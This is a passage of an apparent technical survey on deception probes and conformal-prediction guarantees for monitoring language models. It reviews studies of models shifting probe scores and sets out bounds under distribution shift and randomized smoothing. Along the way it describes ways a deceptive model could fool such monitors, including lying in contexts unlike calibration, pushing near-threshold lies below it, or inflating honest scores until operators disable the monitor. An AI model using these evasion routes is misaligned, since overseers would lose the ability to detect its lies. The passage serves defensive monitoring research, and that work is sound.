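A model that wanted to lower a deception probe's score might not know which concept to think about. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from neuroscience in which people learn to regulate their brain activity by watching a signal derived from it. The researchers told a model to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and to maximize a score, without explaining that the score came from a probe on its activations. Because the sentence never changed, the model couldn't raise the score by choosing different text.

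They tested four models on probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness, at five depths. They checked both the probe's reading and the model's own judgement of the sentence, which made 120 comparisons. In 45 of these, the result differed significantly between sessions that rewarded a high reading and sessions that rewarded a low one. These included 24 of the 40 comparisons for sentiment but only 8 of the 40 for truthfulness. Every effect was smaller than half a standard deviation. For sentiment at the middle layer, the readings rose over the session even when the scores were random.

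Baldelli and colleagues ran a similar test with their 42 readouts on ten models of up to 32 billion parameters. They inserted the same sentence as the model's reply at each of 30 turns, so sessions with the same sentence and instruction differed only in the scores they displayed. They measured the gap between results under the instruction to raise the score and under the instruction to lower it, after subtracting the results with random scores. The gap was 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.4 for Gemma 4 31B, and within 0.2 points of zero for the other seven models.

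These effects are real but tiny. A gap of 1.8 points means an average movement of 0.9 points in each direction, or about 0.04 standard deviations, again assuming a normal distribution. In the running example, a drop of that size would raise the miss rate from 5% to 5.4%.

The two Qwen models showed most of their effect at two-thirds of the network's depth and hardly any at one-third. Kowalski and colleagues also found that control is strongest in the deeper half and suggest placing probes outside the range a model can influence. Placing them in earlier layers would help only if those layers carry enough information about deception.

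In a further experiment, Baldelli and colleagues replaced the arbitrary readouts with six monitors, including one for deceptive answers and one for false statements. They gave eight models sentences that a monitor already flagged and asked them to raise or lower its score while repeating the sentence. Averaged over the monitors, no model learned to lower the score. Qwen3.5-27B produced a gap of about one point, but only by raising the score. Telling the models what the monitor detected often caused the score to rise when they were instructed to lower it. Letting the models reason in writing before each repetition had no lasting effect across the monitors.

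The evidence on deception is weaker than this summary suggests. The deception monitors had AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.82, well below the best published probes, and a model might respond differently to a better monitor. The models also repeated deceptive answers that the researchers had supplied, so none of these experiments tested a model lying on its own initiative.

### Why adding a thought is easier than removing one

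The two larger studies seem at first to disagree. Kowalski and colleagues found that linear probes with a 1% false-alarm rate caught only 5% to 21% of cases where a model suppressed a concept, while Baldelli and colleagues found that no model could lower a monitor's score.

The difference lies in what the models had to suppress. In the copying task, the concept is unrelated to the sentence and enters the activations because the instruction names it, so a model only has to cancel the effect of that mention. Most models brought the concept back to roughly the level it has when it isn't mentioned, where the probe has almost nothing to detect, and few went much further.

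To repeat a false statement, the model has to process it, which produces the representation that the monitor reads. The statement therefore triggers the alarm even without an instruction about the score. The same degree of suppression as in the copying task would only return the score to this normal level, which already triggers the alarm. To avoid the alarm, the model would have to push the score below normal while still producing the same words. In the copying task, only Gemma 4 31B pushed a concept more than one standard deviation below normal, and it failed to lower the scores in the monitor experiment.

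In both studies, models also strengthened a representation more easily than they weakened one. Baldelli and colleagues therefore cite the copying results as consistent with their own. Adding an irrelevant thought would help a deceptive model only if it also lowered the probe's score, and neither study showed this for a deception probe.

The choice of measurement also affects how complete the suppression appears. Lindsey found that most models still represented a word somewhat above baseline when told not to think about it, whereas Kowalski and colleagues usually found it back at baseline. Lindsey measured only the angle between the activations and the word's direction, while the projection also depends on the length of the activation vector. In Gemma 3 27B, the angle still showed traces of the suppressed concept, but the vectors became shorter in the later layers, which brought the projection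 closer to its normal level. A linear probe's score, w·h, depends on both angle and length, so a probe that first scales every vector to the same length might detect some of what a standard probe misses.

It is unclear how far these results extend to stronger models. Baldelli and colleagues regard feedback at every turn as artificially easy, so a model's performance with it should overstate what the model could do against a real monitor. Kowalski and colleagues call their figures minimums because they neither trained the models for the task nor searched for more effective instructions. Both can be right about the models they tested, but neither set of results gives an upper limit on what a larger model, or one whose training rewarded low scores, could do.

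### Acting differently in different contexts

A frozen model can also invalidate the calibration by lying in different situations, or about different things, from those in the calibration set. It doesn't have to control its activations on any given text or choose its words with the probe in mind. Suppose an operator calibrates on lies that the model tells about its instructions in short test conversations, but in use the model lies mostly about whether it finished a long programming task. If the probe gives those lies lower scores, the monitor will miss more of them than the guarantee allows, even though the model and the probe are unchanged.

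A model can shape its own activations without intending to. Training may have rewarded it for reporting success on unfinished work and given it no reason to lie elsewhere. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, could also deliberately behave differently in each.

Context can change the scores even when the model's words stay the same. In the monitor experiments of Baldelli and colleagues, the scores for a fixed sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. This drift was far larger than any change the models produced by trying. A threshold set on the opening turns of a conversation could therefore be badly wrong by the twentieth turn.

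## How much of the guarantee survives when the activations move

The bound on misses weakens gradually as deceptive cases start to score differently. If the distribution of their scores shifts by a total variation distance of d between calibration and use, the miss rate can rise by at most d. Recalibrating can restore the bound, but it is useful only while the model's lies still look different from its honest statements. Once the two look alike, every method's guarantee is either false or vacuous.

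### The total variation bound

Suppose the deceptive cases in the calibration set come from a distribution P and those in use come from a distribution Q, at distance d from P. Then the miss rate in use is at most α + d. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove the matching result for coverage. For a probe with a threshold, the proof takes two steps:

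1. Fix one calibration set and the threshold t that it produces. A miss means that a deceptive case scores below t. This is a single event, so its probability under Q is at most d higher than under P.
2. Step 1 holds for every calibration set, and therefore on average over all of them. The average miss rate under P is at most α, so under Q it is at most α + d.

The model may react to the threshold, so Q can differ from one calibration set to the next. Step 1 still holds as long as no reaction moves the distribution by more than d.

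In the running example, with a gap of 4 between the means and the threshold at 2.355, a fall in the deceptive scores has these effects:

| Fall in deceptive scores | Distance d | Bound on the miss rate | Actual miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 43% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 92% | 91% |

The proof uses only the scores, so d can be the distance between the two score distributions. This is never larger than the distance between the two activation distributions, and Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that it may be much smaller when the data have many dimensions. If a model changes its activations only at right angles to a linear probe's weight vector, the scores stay the same and d is zero, even if the activation distributions are completely different.

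Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a more general bound that holds however the cases depend on one another. They swap the new case with each calibration case in turn and take the distance between the original sequence of n + 1 cases and the swapped one. The loss of coverage is at most the average of these distances. Each swap moves two cases, so if the cases are independent, each distance is at most 2d − d². For a fall of 1, this raises the limit on the miss rate from 43% to 67%. The looser bound is useful when cases influence each other, as successive turns of a conversation do.

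An operator who knew d could compensate by calibrating at α − d. If d were 0.03, calibrating at 2% would give a valid 5% bound, and the false-alarm rate in the running example would rise from 0.9% to 2.6%. With a 1% target, however, a d of 0.01 reduces α − d to zero, and the monitor has to flag everything. A fall of only 0.025 standard deviations produces a d of that size. The effects that Baldelli and colleagues measured on fixed sentences, about 0.04 standard deviations, would push d above 0.01, although the actual miss rate would rise only from 1% to 1.1%.

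Measuring d is also hard. Estimating it requires correctly labelled deceptive cases from actual use, and an operator with enough of those could recalibrate on them instead. In practice, d is an assumption about the model. Barber and colleagues say much the same about their own bound, which is useful only to someone who already has reason to think the distances are small.

### When the loss is as large as the bound

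Total variation distance measures how much probability moves, but not how far. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) gives an extreme example in which all the calibration scores equal one number, all later scores equal another, and coverage is zero. The two numbers can be arbitrarily close. If every lie in the calibration set scored exactly 4 and every later lie scored 3.99, the monitor would miss all the later ones.

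The increase in the miss rate equals the share of deceptive cases that drop below the threshold minus the share that move above it. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) states this as a general identity for coverage. The bound is therefore exact when every case that moves goes from above the threshold to below it. In the running example, about 5% of deceptive cases score between 2.355 and 2.72. Lowering only these scores, by less than 0.4 each, doubles the miss rate to 10% with d at 0.05.

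A uniform fall is less efficient at producing misses, because much of the movement is among high scores that stay above the threshold, so the bound overstates the damage from a fall of 1. Direction also matters, since a rise of 3 has the same d as a fall of 3 but almost eliminates misses. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will rise or fall.

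Hu and Su's experiments show that how much of the guarantee survives depends heavily on where the movement happens. They calibrated prediction sets to a 90% coverage target on four open-weight language models that answered multiple-choice questions alone. The models then saw the same questions alongside an invented discussion in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell to 74%. In one run, 19.8% of the correct answers dropped out of the sets and 3.2% entered them, for a net loss of 16.6 percentage points.

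When the discussion accompanied only a random tenth of the questions, coverage on that tenth fell by 14 points. An adversary who chose the tenth, without knowing the correct answers, could lower its coverage by 36 to 40 points. In one such case, overall coverage fell from 90% to 86%, a drop that an operator watching the average could easily miss. These scores were answer probabilities, not probe readings, and an outsider supplied the misleading context, but the same arithmetic applies to a deceptive model that changes only the lies near the threshold.

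### A limit on clearing honest cases

Recalibrating after the model has changed brings d back to zero and restores the bound on misses. The monitor's usefulness then depends on how well the probe can still distinguish lies from honest statements.

Say that a method clears a case when its prediction set leaves out the label "deceptive". Let α be the miss rate that the method guarantees after the model's response. Let s be the distance, also after the response, between the honest and deceptive distributions of whatever the method reads. Then the method can clear at most α + s of honest cases:

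1. Let A be the set of inputs that the method clears. A deceptive case in A is a miss, so the probability of A among deceptive cases is at most α.
2. By the definition of total variation distance, the probability of A among honest cases is at most s higher. It is therefore at most α + s.

If the method involves randomness, from the calibration set or from added noise, the same argument applies to each outcome and then to the average. The argument does not depend on exchangeability or on how the method sets its threshold, so it also applies to methods with robust coverage, meaning coverage that holds for every change of the input within a stated radius.

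With α = 1% and s = 0.1, a method can clear at most 11% of honest cases. A method can reach this limit if 11% of honest cases and 1% of deceptive ones produce one pattern of activations, all the others produce a second pattern, and the method clears only the first. The running example is less favorable. The last column of this table gives the largest share of honest cases that any rule based on the probe's score could clear at a 1% miss rate.

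| Gap between the means after the response | Distance s | Limit α + s | Share actually clearable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 96% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 69% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 11% | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |

If a model can close the gap, the stated miss rate is therefore false unless the operator recalibrates the threshold. Recalibrating makes the rate true, but the monitor then flags nearly everything.

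When Hu and Su recalibrated on questions that came with the misleading discussion, coverage returned to 90%, but the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. They also looked at a system that acts alone only when the set contains a single answer and otherwise calls a human. After recalibration, it acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the misleading discussion was introduced.

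### What has to look alike

The limit depends on which data the method uses, so s can be small for a probe's scores and large for the activations at the layer where the probe is applied. Processing can reduce the distance between two distributions but never increase it. The distance between the distributions of probe scores is therefore at most the distance between the distributions of activations at that layer, which is at most the distance between the distributions of all the model's activations.

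A model can defeat a linear probe by removing the difference between lies and honest statements along just one of thousands of directions. Another probe on the same layer might still separate the two, and an operator with fresh labelled lies could train one. The activations may therefore still carry the information even when the guarantee for one probe is vacuous.

The model would lose more by closing the gap across a whole layer. Everything it computes after that layer depends on the layer's activations for the tokens so far. If these had the same distribution for lies and honest statements, so would the model's next-word probabilities. A model that erased the difference completely, at every token, could no longer act on that difference, for example by keeping a false story consistent. The same argument applies to partial erasure. If some choice of next word is 30 percentage points more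 likely after a lie than after an honest statement, s is at least 0.3 at every layer.

This gives less protection than it might seem to, because a one-off denial may not require the model to write anything different afterward. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal test, true and false denials looked the same to a reader. A model could also represent the difference between them in a form that the operator's probes miss.

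If the operator can read all activations, the limit may not bind. The earliest layer encodes each token, so the activations together reveal the full text and its context. For a model with fixed weights, the text and context determine everything the model computes, presumably including whether it believes what it is saying. A lie and an honest statement would then never produce exactly the same activations, and s would be 1. But exploiting this would require a classifier that identifies lies perfectly, and nobody knows how to build one. In practice, the relevant s is the one that remains after the best available probe reduces the activations to a score.

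A model can also close the gap between honest and deceptive scores by making its honest statements look deceptive. In the running example, raising honest scores by 3 leaves the miss rate at 5% but increases false alarms from 0.9% to 74%, and an operator may well then switch the monitor off. This may be easier than lowering deceptive scores, since Kowalski and colleagues found that models are better at adding a concept than at suppressing one. But Baldelli and colleagues saw only a tiny effect of this kind on actual monitors.

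### Reweighting for a known shift

If an operator knows exactly how the distribution has changed, conformal prediction can correct for it without new labelled examples. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced the method, known as weighted conformal prediction. Each case with activations h receives the weight

w(h) = (density of h in use) / (density of h at calibration)

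This is a likelihood ratio. It is large for cases that are more common in use than at calibration. The p-value for a new case then adds up weights where the ordinary version counts cases:

p = (total weight of calibration cases that score no higher + weight of the new case) / (total weight of all calibration cases + weight of the new case)

The comparison with α stays the same. In the ordinary proof, if we know the n + 1 cases but not their order, the new case is equally likely to be any of them. After a shift, the probability that it is a given one of them is proportional to that case's weight. The rest of the proof is the same.

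Suppose that 80% of the lies in the calibration set come from short conversations and 20% from long ones, while in use the split is even. Short lies score 4 on average and long ones 3, both with standard deviation 1. The unweighted threshold, set to miss 5% of calibration lies, is 2.0, but it misses 9.1% of lies in use. Reweighting gives each short lie a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each long one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This lowers the threshold to about 1.66, which restores the 5% miss rate but raises false alarms from 2.3% to 4.8%.

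Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. An artificial shift lowered the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals to 82.2%. The correct weights restored it to 90.8%, and weights estimated from the data restored it to 91.0%. To estimate the weights, the researchers trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs and converted its probabilities into odds. This requires many deployment inputs but not their labels.

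Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example with short and long conversations, weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 lies to about 640. The loss can be much larger when scores shift. If deceptive scores in the running example fall by 1, weights based on the scores reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 370. If they fall by 2, it drops to about 18, which is too small for even a 5% bound. Even an operator who knew the exact ratio would therefore soon need new examples.

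Weighted conformal prediction needs the density ratio between deployment and calibration activations, which the operator doesn't know when the model shapes its own activations. Estimating the ratio from unlabelled inputs works only under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. That relation changes if the model starts to lie with activations that used to accompany honest statements. The operator would then need the ratio for deceptive cases alone, but unlabelled traffic mixes them with honest ones. The ratio must also be finite, so the method can't handle lies whose activations had no chance of appearing at calibration.

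Hu and Su note that the likelihood ratio is 1 for every question in their experiment because the questions never changed. Treating the invented discussion as part of the input would turn the change into a covariate shift, but an adversary can rewrite the discussion after seeing any estimate of the ratio, so there is no fixed distribution for the ratio to describe. The same problem arises when a model learns how the operator has adjusted the threshold.

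Weighted methods can allow the cases in use to depend on the calibration data, which *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses as feedback covariate shift. Barber and colleagues describe the original setup as one where the statistician controls the distribution of new inputs and can therefore calculate the weights. With a deception monitor, the model partly controls that distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a valid method exists for any joint distribution of the data, but to run it an operator needs to know how the probability of the data changes when the cases are reordered. If the model reacts, the operator would need an accurate description of how it does so.

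Barber and colleagues avoid the ratio by choosing weights in advance according to how far they trust each calibration case. The loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of the distances, and this limit is smaller when the heavily weighted cases resemble those in use. On data about Australian electricity use, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. If the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee holds in full.

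An operator could use such weights to favor a model's most recent lies. But if the weight falls by 1% with each older case, the total never exceeds 99, the minimum needed for a 1% bound on misses, no matter how many cases the operator collects. Fixed weights also don't help when no calibration case resembles the lies the model tells in deployment. Setting all the weights to zero removes the loss of coverage, but only because the prediction set then contains every label.

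### Changes that do not react

Most shifts have nothing to do with the monitor. Some, such as a change in how common lies are, leave the bound on misses intact, but others are damaging. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, studied a conformal filter that removes unsupported claims from a model's answers. The guarantee was not robust to distribution shift, and at strict targets the filter often left little useful content in the answer.

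Doula and Mühlhäuser audited eight small language models on four classification and multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept the weights and questions the same and tested 12 combinations of numerical precision and temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most likely words. The results below are averages over the eight models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a 90% coverage target.

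| Benchmark | Calibrated under the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, difficult exam questions | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14, sorting texts by topic | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Temperature can have this effect because it stretches or compresses the model's probabilities. Suppose a model wrongly prefers one of two answers, and the correct one has a probability of 27% at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0.5, the same preference gives the correct answer only 1.8%. A cut-off of 10% would therefore keep the correct answer at a temperature of 2 but drop it at 0.5.

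These figures do not carry over directly to activation probes. Temperature acts after the last layer, so it can change which texts the model writes but not the activations on a given text. Precision affects activations. The numerical changes Khatri tested rarely altered a verdict on the same prompt, but storing a model in 4 bits is a more severe change.

The coverage errors in the audit went in both directions. On DBpedia-14, average coverage under mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicted how bad a mismatch would be. A model trying to hide something would push scores in one direction only, and its response could change whenever the operator moved the threshold. Temperature and precision, by contrast, stay as the operator sets them, so the operator can run the same calibration examples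 under each setting and keep the most cautious of the 12 thresholds. Because the setting in use was always one of the 12, this brought coverage back to its target for nearly every model and benchmark in the audit, though it made the prediction sets larger.

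## Robust coverage by randomized smoothing

The corrections above require a description of how the distribution of activations will change, or at least a limit on the total variation distance. Robust coverage requires a limit on how far the activations of any single case can move. Let h be the activations of a new case that is exchangeable with the calibration cases. An adversary may replace h with any other vector h̃ that satisfies

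‖h̃ − h‖ ≤ r

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length and r is a radius that the operator chooses in advance. A method has robust coverage if its prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the adversary does within that radius. For a monitor that bounds misses, this means that at most a share α of deceptive cases go unflagged, even if each one has moved by r in the worst direction.

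The idea comes from research on image classifiers, which often fail when someone changes the pixels slightly, and nearly all the experiments are on images. A typical radius r is 0.25, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a small color photograph, this changes each number by about 0.0045, or roughly one of 255 brightness steps. Activations have no such familiar scale. All the methods below take r as given, though a radius may not describe how a model changes its own activations.

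### Lowering the threshold of a linear probe

A linear probe can have robust coverage without added noise. Replacing h with h̃ changes the score by w·(h̃ − h), which is at most r‖w‖ in absolute value. The operator calibrates as usual and then lowers the threshold by r‖w‖. Any deceptive case that reaches the old threshold with h still reaches the new one with h̃.

In the running example with a gap of 4, setting r‖w‖ to 1 raises the false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 8.8%, and setting it to 3 raises it to 74%. Recalibrating after a uniform fall in scores of the same size would have the same effect, but the robust monitor has these rates even if the model never shifts its activations.

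A limit on distance can be much more useful than one on total variation. With a 1% target for misses, a fall of 0.025 standard deviations in the probe's scores makes the total-variation guarantee vacuous. Lowering the threshold by the same amount offsets the fall and raises false alarms only from 4.7% to 5.0%.

### Smoothing a nonlinear score

The score of a neural-network probe has no single slope, so a short movement in the wrong direction may change it a great deal. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input so that the average output can change only slowly as the input moves. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, combined it with a conformal threshold in these steps:

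1. Take a score S(h, y) between 0 and 1 that is low when the label y fits the case. For the label "deceptive", this could be one minus the probe's estimated probability of deception.
2. Add Gaussian noise v to h, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and average the score over the noise: m(h, y) = E[S(h + v, y)].
3. Apply the inverse normal function: S̃(h, y) = Φ⁻¹(m(h, y)). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.
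4. Calibrate on cases that nobody has moved, and find the threshold τ such that the true label of a new unmoved case has S̃ ≤ τ with probability at least 1 − α.
5. For a case that may have moved, keep every label with S̃(h̃, y) ≤ τ + r/σ.

The last step raises the threshold because a low score here means a good fit. On a scale where high scores indicate deception, the same step would lower the alarm threshold.

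The proof relies on the fact that moving the input by r changes S̃ by at most r/σ. If the true label had S̃ ≤ τ before the move, it has S̃ ≤ τ + r/σ afterward, so it stays in the set. Robust coverage is therefore at least as high as ordinary coverage on unmoved cases, which is at least 1 − α.

To see why the fact holds, picture the noisy copies of h as a cloud. Moving h moves the whole cloud. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the average score over the cloud can't change much, however erratic S is. The worst possible S is a step function, equal to 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other, with the boundary at right angles to the movement. For this function, an average of m becomes exactly

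Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + r/σ)

and for any other function the increase is no larger. If m is 0.10 and r equals σ, the new average is at most 0.39. The limit is the same for every classifier and any number of dimensions.

Smoothing lets the operator know the distance between distributions in advance. Two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation σ and centers σ apart have a total variation distance of 0.38, regardless of why the center moved.

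Gendler and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a 90% coverage target. An attack that made imperceptible changes to the images cut the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction to about 30%. The smoothed method kept its coverage at the target but produced slightly larger prediction sets.

They also proved a lower bound on coverage under attack for operators who keep the original threshold. The operator calculates it by counting how many calibration scores would still satisfy that threshold after getting worse by r/σ. The operator therefore learns the bound only after seeing the calibration data.

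### The average is only an estimate

Researchers cannot compute the average in step 2 exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it by drawing N noise vectors and averaging the N scores. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, point out that using this estimate invalidates the guarantee, because the limit of r/σ applies only to the true average. Gendler and colleagues had left a bound on the estimation error for future work.

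Error margins around the estimates can account for estimation error only if they all hold at once, because the threshold depends on the whole calibration set. Yan and colleagues give the example of 10,000 calibration cases with a 99.9% confidence level for each. The probability that every margin holds is then 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005.

They avoid this by using the estimate itself as the conformal score. A score can include randomness without affecting the rank argument, provided each case gets its own noise from the same source. Only the new case then needs error margins, one before the movement and one after. Each margin is

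b = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

and fails with probability at most β. The operator calibrates at 1 − α + 2β to allow for both failures, and keeps a label y when

Ŝ(h̃, y) − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + r/σ)

where Ŝ is the estimated average and τ is now the threshold on that scale.

This guarantee is valid, but the first results were useless. With a 90% target and r/σ = 0.5, the method returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. This can happen because Yan and colleagues used 256 noise draws and β = 0.001, which makes b about 0.116. Once τ reaches about 0.64, even the worst possible score of 1 satisfies the condition, and every label enters the set.

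They then reshaped the scores before smoothing. Raising a threshold enlarges the prediction sets most when many scores lie just above it, so they ranked each score against 500 extra examples and applied a steep S-shaped function that pushed the ranks away from the threshold, toward 0 or 1. This reduced the average set to 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26 on CIFAR-100. Training the classifier with the robust method in mind reduced the CIFAR-100 average further, to 18. On ImageNet, the reshaped scores and a tighter error margin gave sets of 59 labels. Increasing the number of noise draws from 256 to 4,096 reduced the CIFAR-10 average from 2.29 labels to 1.82.

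### Getting more from each noise draw

Averaging the noisy scores discards most of the information in them. Suppose one case scores 0.5 on every noisy copy, while another scores 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest. Both average 0.5, and if r equals σ, the limit above allows either average to rise to 0.84, but only the second could actually rise that far. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) uses the whole distribution of noisy scores. It divides the range of scores into intervals, applies the normal limit to the probability that a noisy score falls below each boundary, and combines the results into a limit on the average. For the case that always scores 0.5, this limit stays at about 0.5.

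Their prediction sets were smaller than those of the original method at every radius they tried, sometimes by a factor of two or three at large radii. They also moved the work from use to calibration. Instead of computing a limit for every label of every new case, Zargarbashi and colleagues replace each calibration score with the worst value it could take within the radius, and set the threshold from those. The worst-case calibration scores are exchangeable with the worst-case score of the new case, and its actual score can't be any worse. (The same paper treats calibration data that an adversary has altered, which is a different problem.)

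The method still needed thousands of noise draws per input. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, reduced this to about 150 on CIFAR-10 by recording only whether each noisy score reaches a cut-off. For this method, higher scores mean a better fit. They fix a proportion p, such as 60%, and find the highest cut-off that at least p of the noisy copies reach, for at least 90% of calibration cases. (The exact count includes the usual n + 1 correction.) After a movement of r, the proportion for a case that had p is still at least

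Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

With p = 60% and r/σ = 0.5, the limit is 40%, so the robust method keeps a label if at least 40% of the noisy copies reach the cut-off. The limit depends only on p and r/σ, so one calculation covers every case, whereas earlier methods needed at least one calculation for each calibration or test case.

Yes-or-no counts also allow tighter error margins than averages do. On ImageNet with a 90% target and 2,000 draws, the method based on the full distribution returned every label once it allowed for sampling error, while the binary method still gave informative sets. The binary method also works with scores of any size, so an operator could apply it to a probe's raw output without mapping it to the range from 0 to 1.

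### Using a single noisy copy

For a large image classifier, even 150 runs per input is expensive. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, add noise once to each calibration case and once to the new case, then run conformal prediction at a stricter level. They don't estimate any average. Their proof puts a limit on the probability of coverage itself:

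1. Adding independent noise from the same source to every case keeps the cases exchangeable. If the operator calibrates at level 1 − α′, an unmoved new case is covered with probability at least 1 − α′.
2. Hold everything fixed except the noise on the new case, and let β be the probability that this noise leaves the true label in the set. After a movement of up to r, the probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ), by the same normal limit as before.
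3. This expression is a convex function of β, meaning that its graph curves upward. The average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so average coverage after the movement is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α′) − r/σ).
4. To make this equal to the target 1 − α, set 1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).

The adversary must choose the movement without knowing the noise. Anyone who knew the noise vector in advance could choose a movement that works for that noisy copy, and the limit in step 2 would no longer apply because it averages over the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that an adversary can break the guarantee if the noise is fixed. A monitor can keep the noise unknown to the adversary more easily than most systems can, because the operator can add fresh noise to a copy of the activations after the model has computed them. Reusing one noise vector for every case would be risky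 if the model received any feedback from the monitor.

For 90% robust coverage, the operator calibrates at level 1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ). This level rises quickly with r/σ, and so does the number of calibration examples needed. As with the ordinary rule, a threshold exists only if α′(n + 1) is at least 1. The last three columns of this table give the smallest calibration set for three targets. If the method is used to bound the rate of missed deception, every calibration example must be deceptive.

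| r/σ | Calibration level for 90% robust coverage | Examples for 90% | Examples for 95% | Examples for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 26 | 62 | 424 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 88 | 244 | about 2,270 |
| 2 | 99.95% | about 1,940 | about 7,500 | about 130,000 |
| 3 | 99.999% | about 108,000 | about 590,000 | about 20 million |

Increasing σ lowers r/σ, but it also adds more noise to the input. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 with a 90% coverage target. The table gives the average number of labels in the prediction set, out of ten.

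| Radius r | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.12 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.37 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 |

The jumps to ten labels probably come from a shortage of calibration data. At r = 0.37 and σ = 0.25, the formula requires about 350 examples, but each calibration set contained only about 205. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the average set grew from 14 labels at r = 0.06 to 98 at r = 0.5, and at r = 1 it contained all 1,000.

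These sets are about as large as those of the binary method with 64 to 128 noise draws. Using one draw instead of 128 cut the time to process 5,000 ImageNet images with a large classifier from almost six hours to under three minutes. However, the set for a given image varies more from one draw to the next, so a monitor using this method might flag a case on one run and clear it on another.

### The right trade for an activation probe

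The one-sample method takes less computing time but needs more calibration data. This is probably a bad trade for a deception probe, because deceptive examples are hard to collect and extra noise draws take little computing time. The noise is added to the activations, so each draw requires another run of the probe but not of the language model. By the estimate in Cunningham and colleagues, even 2,000 runs of a linear probe would take less than a tenth as much computation as a separate 4-billion-parameter monitor.

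Methods that draw many noisy copies don't need the larger calibration sets. They calibrate at nearly the ordinary level and shift the threshold afterward, so a 1% bound on misses still requires about 100 deceptive examples, plus a few more to allow for sampling error.

They can also produce far fewer false alarms. In the running example, with a gap of 4, a 5% limit on misses and r‖w‖ = 1, lowering the threshold directly gives 8.8% false alarms. The binary method gives the same result if the number of draws is large enough to ignore sampling error, because a linear probe with a cut-off is exactly the step function for which the normal limit is tight. A single draw gives about 41%, even with the best choice of σ. The noise spreads out the scores of both honest and deceptive cases, and the stricter calibration level then lowers the threshold far into the honest range.

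For a linear probe, the operator can use r‖w‖ and skip the noise. Smoothing is useful for probes that are small neural networks, such as those of Hollinsworth and colleagues. An operator should train such a probe on noisy activations too, because Gendler and colleagues found that classifiers that don't tolerate Gaussian noise often give large, uninformative sets.

### Bounds without noise

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) replaces smoothing with neural network verifiers, programs that calculate guaranteed limits on a network's output over all inputs within a radius of a given input. One version applies the verifier to each new case and keeps a label if its best possible score within the radius meets the ordinary threshold. The other applies the verifier to the calibration cases and sets the threshold from their worst possible scores, so new cases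 need no verification.

Jeary and colleagues compared both versions against smoothing on three image datasets, using 1,024 noise draws and a 90% coverage target. The figures are average set sizes under attack, with a radius of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other two datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | TinyImageNet (200 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 1.7 | 6.7 | 38 |
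| Smoothing as repaired by Yan and colleagues | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| The same with reshaped scores | 8.4 | 26 | 91 |
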